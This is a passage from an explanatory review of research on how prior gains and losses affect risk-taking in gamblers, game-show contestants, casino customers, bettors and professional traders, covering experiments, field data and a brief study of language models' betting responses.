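| 1 in 6 | Merkle and colleagues | Gain | +€0.13 | −€0.09 |
| 1 in 2 | Merkle and colleagues | Loss | €0.00 | −€0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | Merkle and colleagues | Gain | −€0.11 | −€0.08 |
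| 5 in 6 | Merkle and colleagues | Loss | −€0.04 | −€0.09 |
| 5 in 6 | Merkle and colleagues | Gain | €0.00 | €0.00 |

The replication only partly reproduced the result for losses. The gap between paper and realized losses, 38 cents in the first experiment, was now 16 cents, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and people with paper losses barely raised their stakes. When Merkle and colleagues pooled the two experiments, the gap was 24 cents and clearly significant. People who had paid for their losses staked 22 cents less than they had in the first round. Paying evidently did not give them a completely fresh start, which fits the older idea that a loss makes people more sensitive to the next one.

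For gains, the gap was 22 cents in Mannheim and 55 cents in Imas's data, although only 24 of Imas's participants were ahead. Merkle and colleagues explain the gap with the cushion from Barberis, Huang and Santos's stock market model, in which losses hurt less while earlier gains cover them. They add that the cushion lasts only until the gambler is paid, because the winnings then become the gambler's own money. Twelve people in Mannheim were ahead by less than the €2 maximum stake, so they could have bet more than they had won, and eleven of them did not. The cushion explanation predicts this, but none of the twelve staked more than €1, so they may have just been cautious.

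The effect appeared only when the chance of winning was one in six. Such a bet is positively skewed, meaning that it offers a small chance of a large prize. One win on a €1 stake puts the player €6 ahead, enough to cover any loss in the next round, and someone who is €3 behind can recover it all with a 50-cent stake. When the chance is five in six, a win on a €1 stake brings in only 40 cents, which leaves little to cover later losses. Even the maximum stake can recover only 80 cents, so players who are behind often cannot break even.

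The data give some support to this explanation. With the one in two chance, people whose paper losses were small enough to recover in the last round raised their stakes by 11 cents, while those who could not break even lowered theirs by 38 cents, but there were only 22 of them and the difference was not statistically significant. The five in six bet might also have produced no effect for a simpler reason. By the third round, people were already staking between €1.60 and €1.78 on average, so a paper gain or loss could not raise their stakes much before they reached the €2 limit.

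Realization may also depend on money physically changing hands. Merkle and colleagues had online participants type "closed" to settle their results. This produced the effect when they copied Imas's online experiment exactly, but the effect was fragile when they changed how the instructions related the last round to the earlier ones.

For a language model, a gain or loss is realized only in the sense that the text describes it that way. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked 25 models how much they would bet after various paper and realized results. Describing a result as paper or realized affected the answers, but larger realized losses led to larger bets, the opposite of the human pattern. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, they found an internal signal that distinguished paper from realized results, but altering it did not reliably change the bets.

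### When winners become more cautious

If paper gains make people bolder, it is harder to explain why players in Heimer and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, whose gains were also on paper, were more likely to stop after winning. Skewness may be part of the answer, because a single coin flip has none. The players also faced a different choice. Everyone in Imas's experiment could make the fourth bet and chose only how much to stake, while the coin-flip players chose whether to realize their gain. Merkle and colleagues cite evidence that people get a burst of pleasure from realizing a result, which would give winners a reason to stop regardless of their attitude to the next bet.

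That reason can't explain every reversal, because one also appeared in an experiment where nobody could stop early to lock in a gain. Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri (2016), in *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, had students choose between pairs of imaginary 50:50 gambles, one riskier than the other. Some choices, such as $0 for certain or a coin flip for $50, were the same for everyone. In the middle of the experiment, some students also faced gambles that could only gain money, while others faced gambles that could only lose money. Students who kept gaining took less risk in the shared choices and students who kept losing took more, and the difference continued after the extra gambles had ended.

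This design also separates having more money from winning. In most experiments, the people who are ahead have also won their bets, and they may gamble more because they feel lucky. Here, both groups got the better outcome of their chosen gamble about half the time, and only the amounts differed. Schneider and colleagues had expected a weaker house money effect if luck was part of the cause, but the effect reversed. Students who put their good results down to luck tended to take less risk, so feeling lucky didn't produce a house money effect either. The money was imaginary, so the students had no winnings to protect or losses to recover. They may have taken their cue from the surrounding gambles. Schneider and colleagues similarly suggest that people carry over the goals suited to gains or losses from one choice to the next.

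How the task is described can also reverse the effect. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Weber and Zuchel in which people who thought of their decisions as a two-stage betting game showed weak signs of the 1990 pattern, taking more risk after gains and less after losses, while those who thought of them as managing a portfolio did the opposite.

Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, found the 1990 pattern where Merkle and colleagues had found no change. Her participants mostly chose negatively skewed lotteries, which usually bring a small gain but occasionally a large loss. It made little difference whether the earlier result was realized or only on paper, so a house money effect can appear without a realization effect.

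## Gamblers, game-show contestants and traders

Gamblers and traders risk their own money, sometimes more than an experimenter could ask students to lose. But researchers who study them rarely control who wins and loses. People who lose heavily at the races have often bet more, or on longer shots, than people who lose a little, and they may have had different attitudes to risk before the first race. Winners may also bet more because they have decided they are good at picking horses, rather than because of the house money effect.

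People who stop betting can distort the averages too. Suppose half the bettors at a track stake €5 a race and the other half stake €20, and the €5 bettors go home after a loss. The average stake among those still betting rises from €12.50 to €20, although nobody has raised their stake. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each person's bets with their own bets at other times.

### Card Sharks

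Robert Gertner (1993), in *Game Shows and Economic Behavior*, studied bets on the American television show *Card Sharks*. Contestants in the bonus round saw a playing card and bet on whether the next one would be higher or lower. The chances were easy to judge, and a past win was no sign of skill. Winners came back for the next show, so some contestants had winnings from earlier shows as well as the current one.

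Money won that day strongly raised contestants' bets, but money won on earlier days did not. Gertner's estimates predict that a contestant who has won $5,000 that day will bet $2,800, while one who has won the same total, but $2,000 of it the day before, will bet $1,544.

The show's rules complicate the comparison. Contestants could bet only the money from that day's bonus round, and on the last card they had to bet at least half of it. With $5,000 in play, a contestant who wanted to bet $1,544 would have had to bet $2,500, so comparing the dollar amounts would exaggerate the effect of the day's winnings. The two predicted bets are also fairly close as shares of the day's money, at 56% and 51%. Some contestants may have bet about half of whatever money they had available.

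A contestant who treats $2,000 won today differently from $2,000 won yesterday seems to keep a separate mental account for each show. This behavior also fits the distinction between paper and realized gains, because yesterday's winnings were safe while today's could still be lost.

### Casino visitors

Casinos often give customers free play, which is credit they can gamble with. Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck (2016), in *Do casinos pay their customers to become risk-averse?*, studied 917 casino customers, some of whom received free play at the entrance. Those who received it placed significantly smaller bets on average than those who didn't, although the house money effect predicts larger bets. They had also lost less of their own money by the time they left.

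This is the opposite of what Jelschen and Schmidt found when they gave students money just before a lottery. The casino customers had come to gamble and had brought their own money, so the gift may have mattered less to them. They may also have used up the credit in small bets before starting on their own cash, which would lower their average bet without changing their attitude to risk. Either way, free play is a windfall, so the result is weak evidence about people who have just won a bet.

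*How do free-play offers affect gambling behavior?* made a larger comparison, using 365 days of records from four casinos. Players' losses and time spent playing did not differ significantly between visits on which they used free play and visits on which they did not. Together, the two results fit the weak average effect in the field experiments that Dan reviewed.

In *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking*, Meier, Flepp and colleagues (2020) used slot machine records from a casino to test the idea behind Imas's experiments. They treated a loss during a visit as a paper loss, because the customer could still win the money back, and treated leaving the casino as realizing it. Customers took more risk after losing during a visit, especially after larger losses. Small losses on one visit did not change risk-taking on the next, but large losses reduced it.

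The published version by Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, also covers gains, and customers took more risk after paper gains too. Slot machines offer small chances of large prizes, the kind of bet for which Merkle and colleagues found a realization effect in the laboratory.

But besides realizing a gain or loss, leaving a casino gives people time to calm down, and a large loss may leave them with less to spend on the next visit. Customers might also raise their bets as an evening goes on whether they are winning or losing, perhaps because they get bored with small stakes or have had a few drinks. The records support Imas's explanation, but they can't isolate the effect of realization as well as an experiment in which only half the players settle up.

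### Horse races

The shift toward long shots in the last race does not show which bettors were behind, so Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2018) used individual betting accounts in *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* They found that people placed riskier bets after gains and safer ones after losses, though bettors who were behind still preferred bets that could bring them back to even.

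The data came from one ten-race meeting near the end of a summer's betting day in Finland. A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Does betting experience matter in sequential risk taking in horse race wagering?* (2018), describes the data in more detail. The 5,217 online bettors staked an average of €37 each over the meeting and lost an average of €10. The researchers measured risk by the variance of the possible results, which rises with both the stake and the odds, and compared each bettor's choices when ahead, behind or level. Bettors were ahead in 14% of the observations, behind in 37% and level in about half. The 1990 comparison between winners and losers did not include a group that was level.

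In the follow-up, Saastamoinen and Suhonen split the bettors by experience, using the order in which they opened their accounts. Being ahead raised the variance of the newer bettors' wagers by about 31%. Because variance grows with the square of the stake, this is like betting 14% more at the same odds, or about €1.40 more on their average stake of €9.60 per race. The more experienced bettors showed no significant change when ahead.

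Losses reduced risk-taking. For an experienced bettor who was €20 behind, the estimates imply a fall in variance of about 21%, equivalent to an 11% smaller stake. Newer bettors also took less risk as their losses grew, but simply being behind, whatever the amount, had little effect on them. Account order is a crude measure of experience, as the researchers acknowledge, since someone with a new online account may have bet at the track for decades.

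According to a press release about the original study, *Losses reduce subsequent risk taking among bettors* (2017), people who were ahead did not tend to bet more than they had won. Quasi-hedonic editing and the cushion model both predict this, but it is weak evidence for either, because many of these bettors would have stayed within their winnings without trying to. The averages in the follow-up imply that bettors who were ahead were up by about €43, while the average stake per race was €11.

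Bettors may also take less risk after losses simply because they have less money left in their accounts. They could transfer more at any time, though, and the researchers took transfers into account. Other Finnish data suggest that the caution lasts beyond the day. The University of Eastern Finland's *Online horse race bettors are less keen to gamble*, which followed more than 9,000 customers of the same betting company, reports that a typical bettor stays away longer after a losing day. Palomäki (2023), in *Playing it safe with the house money*, likewise found that bettors placed smaller bets on the next betting day after a loss, an effect that weakened as the gap between betting days grew.

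### Breaking even with less risk

It may seem odd that bettors took less risk after losses while still trying to break even. The two are compatible because a bettor can choose both the stake and the odds. Suppose the odds are fair. A bet of b euros at k to 1 then wins bk euros with probability 1/(k + 1), and its variance is b²k. For a bettor who is L euros behind, a winning bet breaks even when bk = L. Substituting this into the formula gives

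variance = b × L.

Among bets that would exactly recover the loss, the one with the smallest stake therefore has the lowest variance. For example, a gambler might be €20 behind and usually bet €10 at 4 to 1. The standard deviation in the table is the square root of the variance.

| Next bet | Chance of winning | Position after winning | Position after losing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
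| €10 at 4 to 1, as usual | 20% | €20 ahead | €30 behind | €20 |
| €20 at even money | 50% | Level | €40 behind | €20 |
| €5 at 4 to 1 | 20% | Level | €25 behind | €10 |
| €2 at 10 to 1 | 9% | Level | €22 behind | €6.30 |

Halving the usual stake turns the 4 to 1 bet into a break-even bet and halves its standard deviation. The €2 bet has an even lower standard deviation, although it will probably lose. Suhonen and Saastamoinen conclude that the break-even effect does not necessarily mean that bettors prefer riskier bets. The students who had lost $30 in the 1990 experiment could not reduce their risk in this way, since they could recover the full loss only by giving up a sure $10.

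The calculation also shows how two researchers could disagree about the same bettors. If a person bets €10 at 4 to 1 and then switches to €2 at 10 to 1, their risk-taking has increased when measured by the odds but decreased when measured by the stake or the variance.

### Sports bettors

Sports betting records usually cover many months, so researchers can follow people for much longer than a day. In *Socioeconomic Status and Risk-Taking Anomalies*, Gainsbury, Heirene and colleagues (2025) obtained records of every bet that 4,120 randomly selected customers of an Australian company placed over a year. They totalled each person's results by week and examined how a gain or loss in one week affected betting in the next.

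People were more likely to bet after either a gain or a loss, but they bet more after a gain and tended to bet less after a loss. The lower stakes after a loss appeared only once the researchers adjusted for how much each person had bet the week before. Heavy bettors tend to lose more than light bettors in an average week and to bet more the next, so without this adjustment their losses can seem to cause their heavy betting. Some earlier reports of gamblers raising their stakes to chase losses may have this flaw.

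After a losing week, only people from the most disadvantaged neighborhoods significantly reduced their stakes, while people from the other neighborhoods were more likely to keep gambling. Tighter budgets could explain the reduced stakes even if attitudes to risk did not differ between neighborhoods.

Kristle Romero Cortés and colleagues, including two of the researchers on the previous study, used data on nearly 25,000 bettors in another Australian study, *Wins, Windfalls and Willpower* (2026). They compared betting on one day with results the day before. According to Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, stakes were 41.1% higher after a winning day. After a losing day, bettors chose longer odds but did not raise their stakes. A fair bet of a fixed size has more variance at longer odds, so these bettors, unlike the Finnish ones, seem to have taken more risk after losing.

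Winners had both a recent win and more money to bet, and either could explain their larger stakes. Romero Cortés and colleagues used Australia's tax refund season to study the effect of money alone. Refunds did not lead more people to bet or bettors to choose longer odds, and they raised average bets only among customers the companies' algorithms had already identified as at risk. This suggests that having more cash doesn't explain most of the response to a win. The test is imperfect because refunds go into a bank account, while winnings are already in the betting account and take no effort to bet again.

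In *History-Dependent Risk Preferences* (2020), Angie Andrikogiannopoulou and Filippos Papakonstantinou used sports bettors' choices to estimate each person's prospect theory parameters, such as the strength of loss aversion, and tested whether these depended on earlier results. Gainsbury and colleagues count this study among those that found a house money effect. The method uses both the stake and the odds, so researchers don't have to choose one as the measure of risk. However, the estimates depend on how well prospect theory describes people's betting and on knowing which other bets they considered.

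The sports results are fairly good evidence that winning leads to larger stakes. If two similar groups bet on opposite sides of an evenly matched game, luck largely decides which group wins, so if the winners then bet more than the losers, the result is a likely cause. Comparing weekly totals is a rougher test, because people who make large profits have usually bet on longer odds, and their betting may differ in other ways. Winners may also bet more because a win makes them more confident in their judgment, which is harder to rule out in sports than on *Card Sharks*.

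### Poker players and professional traders

Smith, Levere and Kurtzman found in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (2009) that experienced poker players typically played less cautiously after losing a big pot, apparently hoping to win the money back. This is closer to the casino customers' response to paper losses than to the experienced horse bettors' caution. However, the poker players may have loosened their play because opponents treated them differently after a big loss.

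Findings conflict most sharply in studies of professional traders. In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway (2005) examined the 1998 trades of 426 people who traded Treasury bond futures for their own accounts at the Chicago Board of Trade. A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Traders who had lost money in the morning were about 16% more likely to take above-average risk in the afternoon than those who had made money.

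Two later studies found the reverse. *The house money effect and local traders on the Sydney Futures Exchange* (Frino, Grant and Johnstone, 2008) found that traders took more risk in the afternoon after a profitable morning. *Prior Consequences and Subsequent Risk Taking* (Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) found the same among market makers in Taiwan, who stand ready to both buy and sell and earn the small difference between the two prices.

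Differences in the market or the type of trader don't explain the conflict well. The Taiwanese market makers traded stock-index options, which are quite different from bond futures. But the Sydney traders' results match Taiwan's, even though they traded futures for their own accounts, like the traders in Chicago. Experience and the length of time don't explain the conflict either, because all three groups were professionals and all three studies compared mornings with afternoons.

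How researchers measure risk could matter more. A trader who earns a little on each trade tends to profit from a busy morning, and may hold larger positions in the afternoon if the market stays busy. This would look like a house money effect even if the trader's attitude to risk had not changed. A trader who is slow to close a losing position has a loss in the morning and extra risk in the afternoon, which would look like an attempt to break even.

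Coval and Shumway have evidence that slowness to sell does not fully explain the Chicago pattern. Traders who had lost money in the morning actively bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than those available shortly before. Prices moved back faster after these trades than after other traders' deals, which suggests that the losing traders had no special information. They seem to have accepted worse prices for the chance to recover their losses.

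Gains and losses may also both make traders bolder while the day's account is still open, as they did for the casino customers. Whether winners or losers then take more risk would depend on which effect is stronger in a given market. Gainsbury and colleagues cite the Taiwan study as evidence of more risk-taking after losses as well as gains, while Saastamoinen and Suhonen cite it as consistent with caution after losses. Comparing winning and losing mornings with mornings when the same traders roughly broke even would show whether gains, losses or both had changed their behavior.
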